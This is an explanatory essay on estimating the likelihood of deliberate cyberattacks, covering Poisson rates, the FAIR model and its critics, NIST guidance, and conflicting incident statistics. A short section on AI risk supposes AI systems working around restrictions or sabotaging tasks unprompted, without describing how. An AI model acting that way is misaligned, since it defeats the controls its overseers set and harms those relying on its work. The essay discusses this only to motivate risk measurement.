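# Estimating the likelihood of deliberate cyberattacks: the methods, their critics, and the use of such rates for AI misbehavior

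## What does it mean to put a rate on a deliberate act?

Cyber risk quantification means estimating numerically how often cyberattacks will cause an organization losses and how large those losses will be. Companies use the estimates to decide what to spend on security, and insurers use them to set premiums. The FAIR Institute, an industry body, publishes a well-known framework for making them, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). An analyst using it might conclude that criminals will steal a company's customer records about once in 20 years.

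People quote yearly rates for floods, power cuts and pump failures without much controversy. The theft is different because somebody has to decide to commit it. How much that matters depends on what "once in 20 years" means, and it can mean more than one thing.

### Risk, frequency and probability

A common definition of risk comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), by Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two engineering consultants who drew many of their examples from nuclear power. They wrote that a person who asks about a risk is asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They disliked the shorthand "probability times consequence". It gives the same product for a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million and a certain loss of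 $10,000, though few managers would treat the two alike.

The current edition of FAIR, the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), similarly defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss, for a scenario the analyst has specified. Arguments about deliberate attacks mostly concern the likelihood term, which FAIR analysts usually express as a frequency.

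A frequency is a count of events per unit of time, and it has no upper limit: a company may receive forty fraudulent emails a day. A probability lies between 0 and 1. To get from one to the other, suppose that events arrive at an average rate of λ per year, that the rate does not change, and that one event has no effect on the chance of the next. The probability of at least one event in t years is then

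P = 1 − exp(−λt)

This result comes from the Poisson process, the standard mathematical model of events that occur at random times. If we cut a year into n thin slices, each with a chance λ/n of containing an event, the chance that none of them contains one is (1 − λ/n)ⁿ. This approaches exp(−λ) as the slices get thinner, so the chance of at least one event in the year is 1 − exp(−λ).

For "once in 20 years", λ is 0.05 and P is 4.9%. The FAIR Institute rounds this to 5% and treats "1 in 20 years" and "5% in the next 12 months" as the same estimate. Using the rate as the probability makes little difference for rare events, but it is inaccurate for common ones. An event that occurs once a year on average has a 63% chance of happening in any given year, not 100%.

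The formula also gives a 63% chance that a once-in-20-years event happens at least once in 20 years. Even if the estimate were exactly right, more than a third of companies would go that long without the event, so its absence at a single company is weak evidence that the estimate is too high.

### A count of cases or a degree of belief

For about two centuries, statisticians have argued over whether a probability describes the world or a state of knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick proposed to settle the matter by using "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief.

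A lottery can give degrees of belief a common scale. If a basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, "probability 0.632" means the confidence a person has of drawing a number no higher than 632. A person can then apply the scale to events that will happen once or never.

"Once in 20 years" can express a frequency or a degree of belief. As a frequency, it means that among 1,000 companies like this one, about 50 such thefts will occur each year, affecting about 49 companies because some may suffer two. Anyone with good enough records could check the figure by counting the thefts. As a degree of belief, it describes how confident the analyst is that this company will suffer a theft in the coming year. The analyst is as confident of that as of drawing a marked coupon at random from 1,000 coupons, 49 of which are marked. No single year can refute this judgment. It can be checked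 only by collecting many such judgments and seeing whether the events that the analyst called 5% likely happen about 5% of the time, a property known as calibration.

Sixteen years later, Kaplan (1997) explained in *The Words of Risk Analysis* when each form applies. An analyst uses a frequency for a situation that repeats and a probability for a single occasion, such as a mission to Mars. If a situation repeats, or could repeat in a thought experiment, but nobody yet knows the frequency, the analyst can assign degrees of belief to its possible values. Kaplan called this "probability of frequency" and thought it the most useful of the forms.

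The 1981 paper has a worked case. An engineer wants the yearly rate of turbine trips (emergency shutdowns) at one power plant, and has general knowledge of the design, the plant's own count of trips so far, and the counts at similar plants. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

Here φ is the unknown rate and E is the plant's own record. General knowledge and the similar plants supply the starting curve p(φ), which E then narrows. The result is a curve over possible rates, which is wide when there is little evidence.

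An analyst can follow the same steps for a bank that has never suffered a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment), starting from the experience of other banks. Deciding which cases are similar takes care. Make, age and upkeep probably capture most of what makes turbines similar, but similarity between banks also depends on how each looks to a criminal, which is harder to observe.

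Two analysts can also arrive at the same rate from very different beliefs. Suppose the first is sure that attacks arrive at a steady 0.05 a year. The second thinks there is a 5% chance that a gang has singled out the company and will attack about once a year, and a 95% chance that nobody is interested. Both expect 0.05 attacks a year, so publishing that number alone would not distinguish them. But the first analyst puts the chance of at least one attack in the coming year at 4.9%, while the second puts it at about 3.2% (5% of 63%). If an attack does come, the first analyst keeps the same rate, while the second concludes that the gang exists and raises the expected rate twentyfold.

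### Why a valve is easier than a burglar

The Poisson formula assumes that the rate is *stationary* and that events are *independent*. A rate is stationary if it stays the same over the period it is used for. Events are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the chance of the others. The derivation above gives every slice of the year the same chance λ/n, which requires stationarity, and multiplies the slices' probabilities together, which requires independence.

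A worn valve in a power plant does not meet these conditions perfectly. Wear raises its failure rate, and a manufacturing defect can make several valves from the same batch fail together. But wear is usually slow enough that engineers can use one rate for a year, and they can measure that rate on other valves of the same model. Adding an alarm to the door does not change how fast the metal erodes. Kaplan and Garrick defined the rate of turbine trips as the average over an imaginary run of millions of years at the same plant. This definition is reasonable for machinery because one can imagine the plant staying the same.

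A steady rate is harder to imagine for a burglar. A burglar who sees a new alarm may go next door, and one who succeeds in March may come back in April because of that success. Word of an easy house may also reach other burglars. The rate then depends on what the householder does and on what has already happened, so both assumptions fail, at least for a single house. The yearly total for a whole city might still be fairly steady. The main objection to the practice is that defenders may not be able to rely on such figures when attackers adapt.

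### How security analysts came to use yearly rates

The people who first wrote yearly rates into US government guidance on computer security saw this difficulty. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) told federal agencies to compute an "annual loss expectancy", now usually called annualized loss expectancy. This is the loss from each event multiplied by its yearly probability, summed over all events. The arithmetic was easy for power failures. The Bureau took four lengths of outage with yearly probabilities of 0.75, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.09, multiplied each probability by the cost of the delay, and added the results to get $38,860 a year.

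The Bureau wrote that human acts were harder to project because there was no easy way to estimate how probable they were. It still worked through an example, in which an embezzler tampers with payment programs. It assumed that the embezzler would slip in a fraudulent change no more than once in every ten legitimate ones, and that the agency would certainly detect a theft of 1% of the money. The expected loss across three programs came to $155,000 a year. The Bureau then conceded that this might look improbable, and suggested that repeated analysis could bring the figure down to $20,000, though only the analyst's judgment had changed. The Bureau defended the attempt on the grounds that it forces an agency to notice which programs are exposed. That seems a fair reason to do the exercise, but it gives less support to the resulting number.

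Five years later the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), known as FIPS 65, made the method simpler and cruder. Analysts were to pick a frequency from a scale that ran from once in 300 years to 100 times a day, with each step roughly ten times the last, because an estimate within a factor of ten was good enough for most purposes.

In one of the guideline's examples, the Bureau estimates the rate of a deliberate act with no history, in effect by counting the people who could commit it and guessing how many would. Between a hundred and a thousand employees know how to divert government checks to a false address without detection. The Bureau reasoned from common sense that this would happen far more often than once in 30 years and probably far less often than once in ten days, which left once in three years or once in a hundred days. It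 would choose the lower rate if one or two hundred people know the trick, and the higher if nearly a thousand know or if managers tolerate some dishonesty. For a fraud worth $10,000, the annual loss is about $3,000 at the lower rate and about $30,000 at the higher.

In 2002 the Bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, replaced the 1974 National Bureau of Standards guidelines with a risk guide, Special Publication 800-30. The new guide dropped the yearly rate and had assessors give likelihood a single rating of high, medium or low, after weighing the attacker's motivation and capability together with the strength of the defenses. A "low" rating could therefore mean that nobody wanted to attack or that nobody could succeed.

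In the 2012 revision, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, NIST had assessors first judge how likely an adversary is to start an attack within a stated period, then separately judge how likely the attack is to do harm once begun, and then combine the two judgments. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* illustrates this with a flood of traffic aimed at a website: one estimate covers how often attackers will try it, and another covers whether the site will go down when they do. The division is useful because the two estimates need different evidence, since a company can test its own website but not the people who might attack it.

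NIST also has assessors estimate the likelihood of accidents, equipment failures and natural disasters from historical evidence and other data, but for adversaries they typically judge intent, capability and targeting, meaning how closely the adversary has focused on this particular organization. The guide uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries changing their timing, target, resources or method in response to defenses. It does not prescribe a formula for combining the judgments, and assessors may record them as words or scores. FAIR analysts similarly separate the attempt from its success, but they estimate how many attempts occur per year, and insurers who sell cyber cover have to assume some frequency to set every premium.

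### Why the question has come up for AI

AI developers and regulators now want likelihoods of the same kind. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls on signatories to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. California's law SB 53 and the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit also call for risk assessment. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that all three largely leave the method open, and that the code does not define "state of the art".

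Some of the harms in question are attacks by people who use AI. Others would be acts the AI system takes without being told to, such as working around a restriction or sabotaging a task. Engineers have long estimated the probability of failures, but they have much less experience doing so for acts chosen from among alternatives. Cyber risk is one of the few fields where analysts already routinely estimate the likelihood of such acts and put a price on the result. Jackson and colleagues call FAIR the most mature earlier attempt to bring actuarial-style numbers to cyber risk. They also caution that such frameworks were built for human attackers with relatively stable characteristics and do not account for an AI system that is itself the attacker.

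## How does FAIR turn an attacker's choices into a yearly frequency?

FAIR analysts break the frequency of a theft into smaller questions. How often is a criminal in a position to attempt it? How likely is a criminal in that position to try, and how likely is an attempt to succeed? In the current edition of the model, the FAIR Institute arranges the answers in a tree. The likelihood side of the tree comes down to three formulas:

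loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action

susceptibility = P(threat capability > resistance strength)

The table defines each factor and gives a value for an invented company that worries about the theft of its customer records.

| Factor | What the analyst estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often an attacker is in a position to act against the asset | 8 a year |
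| Probability of action | The chance that an attacker in that position acts | 0.1 |
| Threat event frequency | How many attempts to expect, successful or not | 0.8 a year |
| Threat capability | Where the attackers rank in skill and resources among all attackers | 50th to 90th percentile |
| Resistance strength | The rank of the most capable attacker the defenses can stop | 70th to 90th percentile |
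| Susceptibility | The chance that an attempt causes a loss (older FAIR texts call this "vulnerability") | 0.25 |
| Loss event frequency | How many successful thefts to expect | 0.2 a year |

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so under these formulas losses are never more frequent than attempts. A rating table can break this rule, and Freund and Jones (2015), in *Measuring and Managing Information Risk*, the handbook on the method, found an example in NIST's 2012 guide. The guide's table combines a "low" likelihood that an attack starts and a "high" likelihood that it then does harm into a "moderate" overall likelihood, which is higher than the likelihood that the attack starts.

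### Where the attacker's decision comes in

In the FAIR Institute's example, a cybercriminal is in contact with a web application if they know it exists and can reach it over the network unimpeded. An analyst might count a criminal who can reach a website all year as one contact or as 365, one per day, but the higher count requires a correspondingly lower probability of action.

The Open Group, an industry consortium that publishes its own edition of FAIR, distinguishes three kinds of contact in its *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* (2021). Contact is random when a thief stumbles on an unlocked office, regular when a cleaning crew passes the same desk every evening, and intentional when a spy seeks out a particular company. The spy chooses the company before any contact, so contact frequency already reflects some of the attacker's intent.

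FAIR accounts for an attacker's intent mostly through the probability of action. This factor matters only for agents that can choose not to act. For a tornado that reaches a house, it is close to 1. For rational attackers, the FAIR Institute has analysts derive it from the attacker's perception of the act's value, effort, and risk. The Open Group also counts malicious programs as "thinking" agents, but treats them as extensions of the people who created them.

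The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)* (2021), the companion standard, has an example of each perception. Storing fewer personal records in one place makes a company's database look less valuable to a thief, and encrypting the database makes the data look harder to steal. New surveillance cameras at a cash machine make theft there look riskier. A camera that attackers don't notice does not deter them, even if it later helps to convict one, because only their perceptions count here.

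Neither organization gives a formula for turning the three perceptions into a probability. The Open Group describes a weighing of costs and benefits in which a smaller payoff, more effort or worse consequences should each lower the probability, but the analyst still has to decide whether it is, say, 0.1 or 0.3. The FAIR Institute says in a footnote that not all thinking attackers are rational, but it offers no separate method for those who are not.

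### From an attempt to a loss

An attempt succeeds if the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defenses. FAIR analysts express both as percentiles of the attacker population, so defenses at the 80th percentile stop only the weakest 80% of attackers. Analysts normally enter a range for each, because attackers differ and nobody knows exactly how strong the defenses are.

In the example, criminals come into contact with the database 8 times a year and act on one contact in ten, which makes 0.8 attempts a year. Suppose their capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and the database's resistance anywhere between the 70th and 90th. Half the time, their capability is below the 70th percentile and the attempt fails. The other half of the time, both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between the 70th and 90th percentiles, so half of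 those attempts succeed. Susceptibility is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.25 gives 0.2 thefts a year, or one every five years on average. By the Poisson formula, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%.

The breakdown is mainly useful for comparing defenses. Suppose the company can buy a product that lifts its resistance to between the 80th and 95th percentiles. Susceptibility would then fall to about 0.083 and the loss event frequency to 0.067, or one theft every 15 years. The company can weigh that improvement against the product's price.

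The Open Group sorts security measures by the factor they change. Firewalls reduce contact, deterrents reduce the probability of action, and a third group makes attempts less likely to succeed, usually by raising resistance. A fourth group limits the damage after a successful attack.

### Ranges and simulation

Nobody knows that the contact frequency is exactly 8, so analysts usually enter a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Many then fit a PERT distribution, named after a project-planning technique from 1958. This is a smooth hump that starts at the minimum, peaks at the most likely value and ends at the maximum. Its mean is

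(minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

Suppose the analyst gives contact frequency a minimum of 2, a most likely value of 8 and a maximum of 20, for a mean of 9. The values for the probability of action are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, for a mean of 0.12.

Combining whole curves by hand is awkward, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

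1. Draw one capability and one resistance, and note whether the capability is higher. After many draws, the share of wins is the susceptibility, here about 0.25.
2. Draw a contact frequency and a probability of action from their curves. Draws of 11 and 0.15 would give 1.65 attempts a year.
3. Multiply by the susceptibility. This simulated year then has an expected 0.41 thefts.
4. Draw a whole number of thefts from a Poisson distribution with that mean. With a mean of 0.41, the draw is zero about two times in three.
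5. For each theft, draw a financial loss from another curve, and add up the losses for the year.
6. Go back to step 2 and repeat several thousand times.

The simulation produces a large set of imaginary years, from which an analyst can calculate the average loss or the share of years in which losses exceed $1 million. With these ranges, the average frequency is 0.27 thefts a year instead of 0.2, because both ranges stretch further above the most likely value than below it. The chance of at least one theft in a year rises from 18% to about 23%. The middle 90% of the simulated rates run from below 0.1 a year to above 0.5, which gives a manager a fairer idea of the uncertainty than "once in five years" does.

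Even so, the simulated range can be too narrow. The Open Group wants analysts to choose a minimum and maximum that leave a 5% chance of a value below the minimum and a 5% chance of one above the maximum. A PERT curve gives no probability to values beyond its ends, so an analyst who enters those figures as the ends excludes that 10%. Coleman (2010) reports that people asked for a minimum and maximum, without feedback on their accuracy, give values near the 20th and 80th percentiles. A curve with those ends leaves out about 40% of the outcomes.

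The FAIR Institute doesn't require expert estimates or PERT curves, so analysts can use better data or a more suitable distribution where available.

### Why analysts often skip the attacker's reasons

Analysts seldom work through the whole tree. Freund and Jones write that they "almost never" derive threat event frequency from contact frequency and probability of action, and that they could probably "count on two hands" the times they had found doing so useful. Jones created FAIR, so this is strong evidence about how experienced users work, though it is not a survey of them.

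Their reasons are that they rarely have trouble estimating the number of attempts directly and that the probability of action is hard to estimate well. The Open Group similarly advises analysts to work as high in the tree as the evidence allows. If a loss has happened recently, analysts may be able to estimate the loss event frequency itself. The FAIR Institute's 2025 standard also accepts estimates at the level of threat events.

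Direct estimation avoids some needless guessing, but analysts can still confuse contacts with threat events. Freund and Jones describe people who reason that a website is attacked every few seconds. One attack every five seconds would be about 6.3 million a year. Even a susceptibility of 1% would then mean 63,000 losses a year, which should have put the company out of business long ago. Much of this traffic is scanning by people looking for weaknesses, which Freund and Jones count as contact. They concede that the boundary is unclear because some scans are more hostile than others.

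In one example, an analyst estimates between 0.1 and 0.5 threat events a year, most likely 0.3. This estimate is easy to use in a simulation, but it doesn't explain why anyone would attack. If the black-market price of customer records doubles, an analyst who has estimated the probability of action at least knows which factor to revise, while one who estimated the frequency directly has to guess again. The same problem arises with a deterrent, because it only changes the probability of action, which the second analyst never estimated.

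FAIR lets analysts account for the attacker's reasons, but if Freund and Jones's practice is typical, most skip this step and directly estimate how often people will try, much as the National Bureau of Standards did for check fraud in 1979. A careful analyst may consider motive before choosing the number, but a reader cannot recover that reasoning from the number alone.

Freund and Jones use the label "unstable" to warn about a risk that has no preventive controls and produces few losses only because few people try. Risks from database administrators and other trusted insiders are common examples. The company above, with 0.8 attempts a year and a susceptibility of 0.25, expects 0.2 losses a year. So does an undefended company that faces 0.2 attempts a year. If each faces one more attempt a year, the defended company expects 0.45 losses and the undefended one 1.2. A single loss frequency does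 not show this difference, and Freund and Jones want analysts to report it separately.

In *MAGIC*, Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues (2022) propose replacing the direct expert estimate with a likelihood calculated from questionnaires about a company's employees, security maturity, complexity and attractiveness as a target. Including attractiveness brings back part of the attacker's motive, though the defender judges what an attacker would want.

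### Percentiles that nobody has measured

The percentile scale is probably the weakest part of the model. Nobody has ranked the world's attackers from 1 to 100, so an analyst who places a gang at the 75th percentile has nothing to check the figure against. The FAIR Institute calls both capability and resistance abstract measures and says that capability is not an empirical one. The Open Group compares resistance to the strength rating of a rope, but says security controls lack a scale as well defined as pounds per square inch.

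Small changes in the percentiles have large effects on susceptibility. If the analyst in the example moves the criminals' range up by ten points, to between the 60th and 100th percentiles, susceptibility doubles to 0.5. Moving the range down by ten points instead lowers susceptibility to about 0.06, roughly an eighth of the higher figure. Two reasonable people could easily disagree this much about the range, and they could not settle the disagreement with data.

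The comparison group is also unclear. The Open Group mostly ranks attackers against all potential attackers, but a summary table in its taxonomy ranks them "within a Threat Community", a group that shares key characteristics. A gang that is average among ransomware gangs might rank very high among everyone who has ever tried to break into a computer. And because the scale is relative, a company's resistance rating falls when attackers acquire better tools, even if its defenses have not changed.

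The Open Group answers that analysts can avoid the scale when they have records. A company that has logged 40 attempts and 2 losses can put susceptibility at 5% without using percentiles. This works for common attacks such as fraudulent emails, but it helps much less with a rare and damaging theft, for which a company may have recorded few attempts and no losses.

*A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Wang, Neil and Fenton, 2019) proposes replacing the percentile comparison with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In the paper's example, an asset has three weaknesses, and two controls may reduce them. The chance that a control works depends on how well it is designed and how widely the company has deployed it.

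Experts may still have to supply the probabilities. But a company can check how many of its machines have a control installed, and it has no similar way to check a percentile. I think this is a real improvement, though someone has to build a model for each kind of asset.

### Factors that move together

The Open Group assumes that the risk factors are independent, so a high value of one doesn't make a high value of another more likely. This is hard to believe because, in its own account of the attacker's decision, the perceived effort of an attack depends on how vulnerable the asset looks. A visible improvement in resistance should therefore also lower the probability of action.

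For example, the calculation in which the product cut thefts to one every 15 years kept the probability of action at 0.1. If criminals notice the product and half of those who would have attacked lose interest, that probability falls to 0.05 and thefts fall to one every 30 years. An analyst who assumes that the product doesn't change the probability of action would therefore undervalue it.

In *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, a senior risk manager argues that even a large bank with inadequate defenses may suffer fewer attacks if criminals believe it is strong. The manager cites payment-network frauds that were concentrated on banks in emerging markets. The example fits the argument, but those banks may also have been easier to rob.

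Attackers' skill and willingness to act may also be linked, which can change the estimate greatly. In the example, half of the eight yearly contacts come from attackers below the 70th percentile, who always fail, and half from attackers above it, who succeed half the time. If both groups act on 10% of contacts, the company expects 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2 thefts a year. Now suppose that skilled attackers act on 18% of contacts because they expect to succeed, while the less skilled act on 2%. The company then expects 0.36 thefts a year. With the percentages reversed, it expects 0.04, a ninth as many, even though the average probability of action is 10% in both cases.

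The Open Group's partial remedy is to analyze groups separately if their capabilities or frequencies of action differ significantly. An analyst who treats skilled and unskilled criminals as two scenarios and adds the results gets 0.36 without changing the formulas. But the analyst must first suspect the difference, and must then estimate a probability of action, or at least a number of attempts, for each group.

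A Bayesian network can represent the dependence directly. *Incorporating FAIR into Bayesian Network for Numerical Assessment of Loss Event Frequencies* (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2018) combined the two methods for threats to smart electricity grids, because FAIR's five frequency classes could give many threats the same rating. Wang and colleagues later rebuilt the whole FAIR model as a Bayesian network, then added an attacker who observes the defender's choice.

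In their illustration, the attacker deploys a matching attack capability with probability 0.9 if the defender has installed a certain defense, and 0.7 otherwise. The defense costs 100 units and a successful attack costs 200. The defender's expected loss is 128 with the defense and 144 without it, so the defender does better by installing it.

The numbers are invented, and the direction of the attacker's response is an assumption. Here the attacker works harder against a defended target, whereas in the Open Group's examples attackers lose interest. To build the network, the analyst has to choose one response and write it down, but the network does not show which is right. A harder question than independence is whether any fixed table of responses can describe an attacker who keeps adapting.

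### Does multiplying guesses help?

TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on FAIR*, a 2007 blog post, contains an early and blunt attack on the whole procedure. The post criticizes an example from FAIR's introductory paper, in which a bank executive has stuck a note with a username and password to a computer monitor. The paper considers whether the cleaning crew will misuse them. It rates the frequency of attempts as low, because cleaners are generally honest and may not see the note as valuable, and rates their capability as medium.

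The blogger asks what this guess is based on, and whether anyone had checked if spies infiltrate cleaning crews or if this crew's employer runs background checks. The blogger counts five such guesses and asks how arbitrary inputs could produce "non-arbitrary output".

Breaking a question into parts can help someone without direct knowledge reach a sensible estimate, but it does not add knowledge. The Open Group's example is estimating how many plays Shakespeare wrote. Someone who knows the plays might say 20 to 40. Someone who doesn't could estimate one to three plays a year over a career of 10 to 30 years, which gives a wider range of 10 to 90.

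When estimates are multiplied, the error in the product depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose an analyst could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction on each of contact frequency, probability of action and susceptibility. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the product should be within a factor of about 3.3 with similar confidence. If a pessimistic analyst overestimates all three by a factor of two, the product is eight times too high. So estimating the parts separately is worthwhile when a direct guess would be less accurate than the product, or when the parts bring in evidence that a direct guess would ignore. Freund and Jones's habit of stopping at threat events is consistent with this, since they find the parts harder to estimate than the whole.

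The simulation can also underestimate rare, large losses. Wang and colleagues tested the Open Group's spreadsheet tool, which represents inputs with triangular curves, similar to PERT curves but cruder. When the inputs were triangular, the tool agreed well with a simulation of one million samples. They then used frequencies with a long tail, meaning a small chance of a very bad year. In one test, both methods gave an average loss of about 14,000 units, but the tool put the 99th percentile at 29,705, while the full simulation put it at 42,892. The tool therefore underestimated the one-in-a-hundred-year loss by 31%.

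This is a fault in the tool, since FAIR does not prescribe triangular curves. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Agena, which makes the Bayesian network software they used. The network closely matched the full simulation, but any Monte Carlo program with the right curves would do the same.

To avoid false precision, the Open Group has a rule that results should carry no more significant digits than the least precise input. In the example, an analyst would report "about 0.2 thefts a year" rather than 0.204. The rule is sensible, but it does not correct an input that is wrong by a factor of five.

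Jones has replied to a later round of critics, some of them selling rival models. In *Attacking FAIR*, he argues that uncertainty is unavoidable in measuring cyber risk and that collecting more data brings diminishing returns. In *Jack Jones Rebuts 'FAIR Fatigue'*, he responds to the charge that FAIR focuses excessively on fine-grained probabilities by saying that analysts can work at a higher level of the tree whenever the detail does not help. He adds that FAIR is open to inspection, so an executive can ask where a number came from, whereas users of a proprietary model have to trust the vendor.

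The point about inspection is a good one, since TaoSecurity's blogger could object to the cleaning-crew estimate only because the paper gave each guess and the reason for it. But this openness doesn't make errors less likely. For deliberate attacks, estimating higher in FAIR's tree also leaves out the attacker's reasons. The blogger also asked whether anyone had tested FAIR's results against those of other methods, and Jones reported no such test in his two replies.

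## Where do the input numbers come from, and do they agree?

The usual sources for an input to a FAIR model, such as 0.8 attempts a year, differ in what they count and what they divide that count by.

| Source | How it gives a yearly rate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | Organizations reporting an attack in the past year ÷ organizations that answered | Attacks that nobody noticed or wants to admit |
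| Public incident records | Incidents that became public in a year ÷ firms that could have had one | Incidents that nobody disclosed |
| Insurance claims | Claims in a year ÷ policies in force | Uninsured firms, and losses that are excluded or too small to claim |
| A company's own logs | Events recorded ÷ years of records | Undetected intrusions, and rare events that have yet to happen |
| Expert judgment | An expert states a probability or a range | Whatever the expert doesn't know |

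*Reviewing Estimates of Cybercrime Victimisation and Cyber Risk Likelihood* (Woods and Walter, 2022) compared 48 studies, whose estimates of the likelihood of a "cyber attack" ranged from 0.21% to about 66% a year. For a company that would lose $1 million in an attack, the average loss would be $2,100 a year at the lowest estimate and about $660,000 at the highest.

Surveys gave rates roughly ten times as high as studies of reported incidents did. The studies also gave higher rates for firms than for individuals, and for large firms than for small ones. Their findings conflicted on whether attacks were becoming more common.

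### What counts as an attack

Three recent publications show how much of this spread can come from definitions. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes yearly with the Home Office, is based on interviews with 2,112 businesses in late 2025. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the research firm Cyentia Institute, models public incident records. It is the firm's latest study of overall frequency, since the 2026 "Xtreme" edition covers only the most costly 5% of incidents. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on case records from almost a hundred organizations.

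| Figure | What it counts | Among whom |
|---|---|---|
| 43% a year | Any breach or attack that the business noticed | UK businesses (DSIT) |
| 19% a year | Cyber crimes, including some phishing | UK businesses (DSIT) |
| 3% a year | Cyber crimes other than phishing | UK businesses (DSIT) |
| 1% a year | Ransomware | UK businesses (DSIT) |
| 9.3% a year | Publicly known security incidents | Firms already in an incident database (Cyentia) |
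| 48%, not a yearly rate | Ransomware | Confirmed data breaches (Verizon) |

The first four figures come from the same survey. The 43% is so high mainly because of phishing, which DSIT defines broadly enough to include staff merely receiving a fraudulent email. About half the businesses in that 43% reported only phishing. The figure also includes accidental breaches, so it is not purely a rate of deliberate acts.

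In FAIR's terms, the 43% is closer to a measure of threat events than of loss events. Even the 19% includes phishing emails aimed at a particular organization, whether or not anybody opened them. The median business that had a breach or attack reported that its most disruptive one cost £0. An analyst who entered 43% as a loss event frequency and multiplied it by the cost of a serious breach would greatly overstate the risk.

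These percentages are also unsuitable as frequencies, because some businesses suffer many crimes. DSIT estimates that UK businesses experienced 5.19 million cyber crimes in a year, or about 3.7 per business. If crimes occurred independently and at the same rate for every business, the Poisson formula implies that more than 97% of businesses would have had at least one, but only 19% did. Victims had a median of three crimes and a mean of 19, so a small group accounts for most of the total and the average of 3.7 is a poor guide to most businesses.

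The length of the period matters too. *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (Australian Institute of Criminology, 2021) reports a survey of 11,840 adults, of whom 34% had at some time been victims of "pure" cybercrime, meaning crime directed at computers, and 14% had been victims in the past year. Reading the 34% as a yearly figure would therefore overstate the yearly rate by a factor of more than two. At a steady 14% a year, with victims chosen at random, the total would reach 34% in under three years. The lifetime figure is presumably no higher because the same people are often victims again, or have forgotten older incidents, or because the rate has risen.

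Industries can rank differently under different definitions, even careful ones. Verizon calls an event an incident if it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach only if somebody unauthorized is confirmed to have obtained data. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) lists more incidents in finance than in healthcare (3,809 and 1,492) but fewer breaches (1,300 and 1,438).

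Some of the contradictory trends may have a similar explanation. Ransomware rose from 44% to 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, while the share of UK businesses reporting it fell from 3% to 1%. Both could happen in the same country, because ransomware's share of breaches rises when other breaches fall faster than ransomware does.

Sampling error is also a problem for small groups. The share of large UK businesses reporting a crime other than phishing fell from 15% to 6% in a year, but DSIT's sample had only 155 large businesses, so 6% is about nine companies. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation found the statistics clear and insightful overall but asked DSIT to state margins of error more plainly (*Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, 2026).

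### How many firms could have been attacked?

A survey has a known denominator, the number of organizations that answered. Researchers who start from public incidents have to decide how many firms to divide by, and nobody has a reliable count of the world's active firms.

In the Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2022* (2022), an earlier edition of the same study, the analysts did the calculation twice. For a lower bound they used all registered organizations in the United States. For an upper bound they used only firms that already appeared in their incident database. The chance of at least one incident in a year came out as follows:

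| Annual revenue | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.46% | 11.53% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 6.56% | 17.04% |
| More than $100 billion | 29.30% | 29.33% |

The choice changes the estimate by a factor of 25 for the smallest firms in the table but makes no difference for the largest, presumably because almost all of the largest have had a publicly known incident.

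The upper bound of 11.53% mostly reflects how Cyentia selected the firms. Every firm in that calculation had at least one incident during the ten years of data, so the average had to be at least 0.1 incidents per firm per year, or 10%, which is only a little below the upper bound.

The 2025 edition gives only the upper bound. Cyentia argues that firms prone to incidents have probably already had one, and that a cautious figure suits risk management. The upper bound is reasonable for a firm with past incidents, but 9.3% is not a good estimate of the chance that a small company with no past incidents will have one next year.

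Differences in definition and denominator could together produce the whole range that Woods and Walter found. In the UK survey, moving from "any breach or attack" to "crime other than phishing" lowers the rate by a factor of about 14. Cyentia's change of denominator changes the rate by a factor of 25. Together, these make a factor of about 350, and Woods and Walter's highest figure is about 310 times their lowest. This doesn't prove that the two choices explain the spread, but it makes the spread poor evidence that the underlying risk is unknowable.

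Public records also miss incidents, which makes the numerator too small. Among UK businesses that noticed a breach or attack, only 40% reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the company. This probably explains part of the tenfold gap between surveys and reported incidents. Disclosure rules also vary, so a sector can have a higher recorded rate because it discloses more of its incidents. Cyentia attributes the public sector's high incident rate to its stricter disclosure rules.

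Incidents are also often reported late. Cyentia's main database showed a fall in incidents in the last quarter of 2024, but the company Feedly searched news and other current sources and found more than 3,500 in that quarter, enough to make up for the fall. News coverage, however, is biased toward expensive incidents. The median loss in Feedly's 2024 cases was $28.5 million, compared with $950,000 in the main database for the same year.

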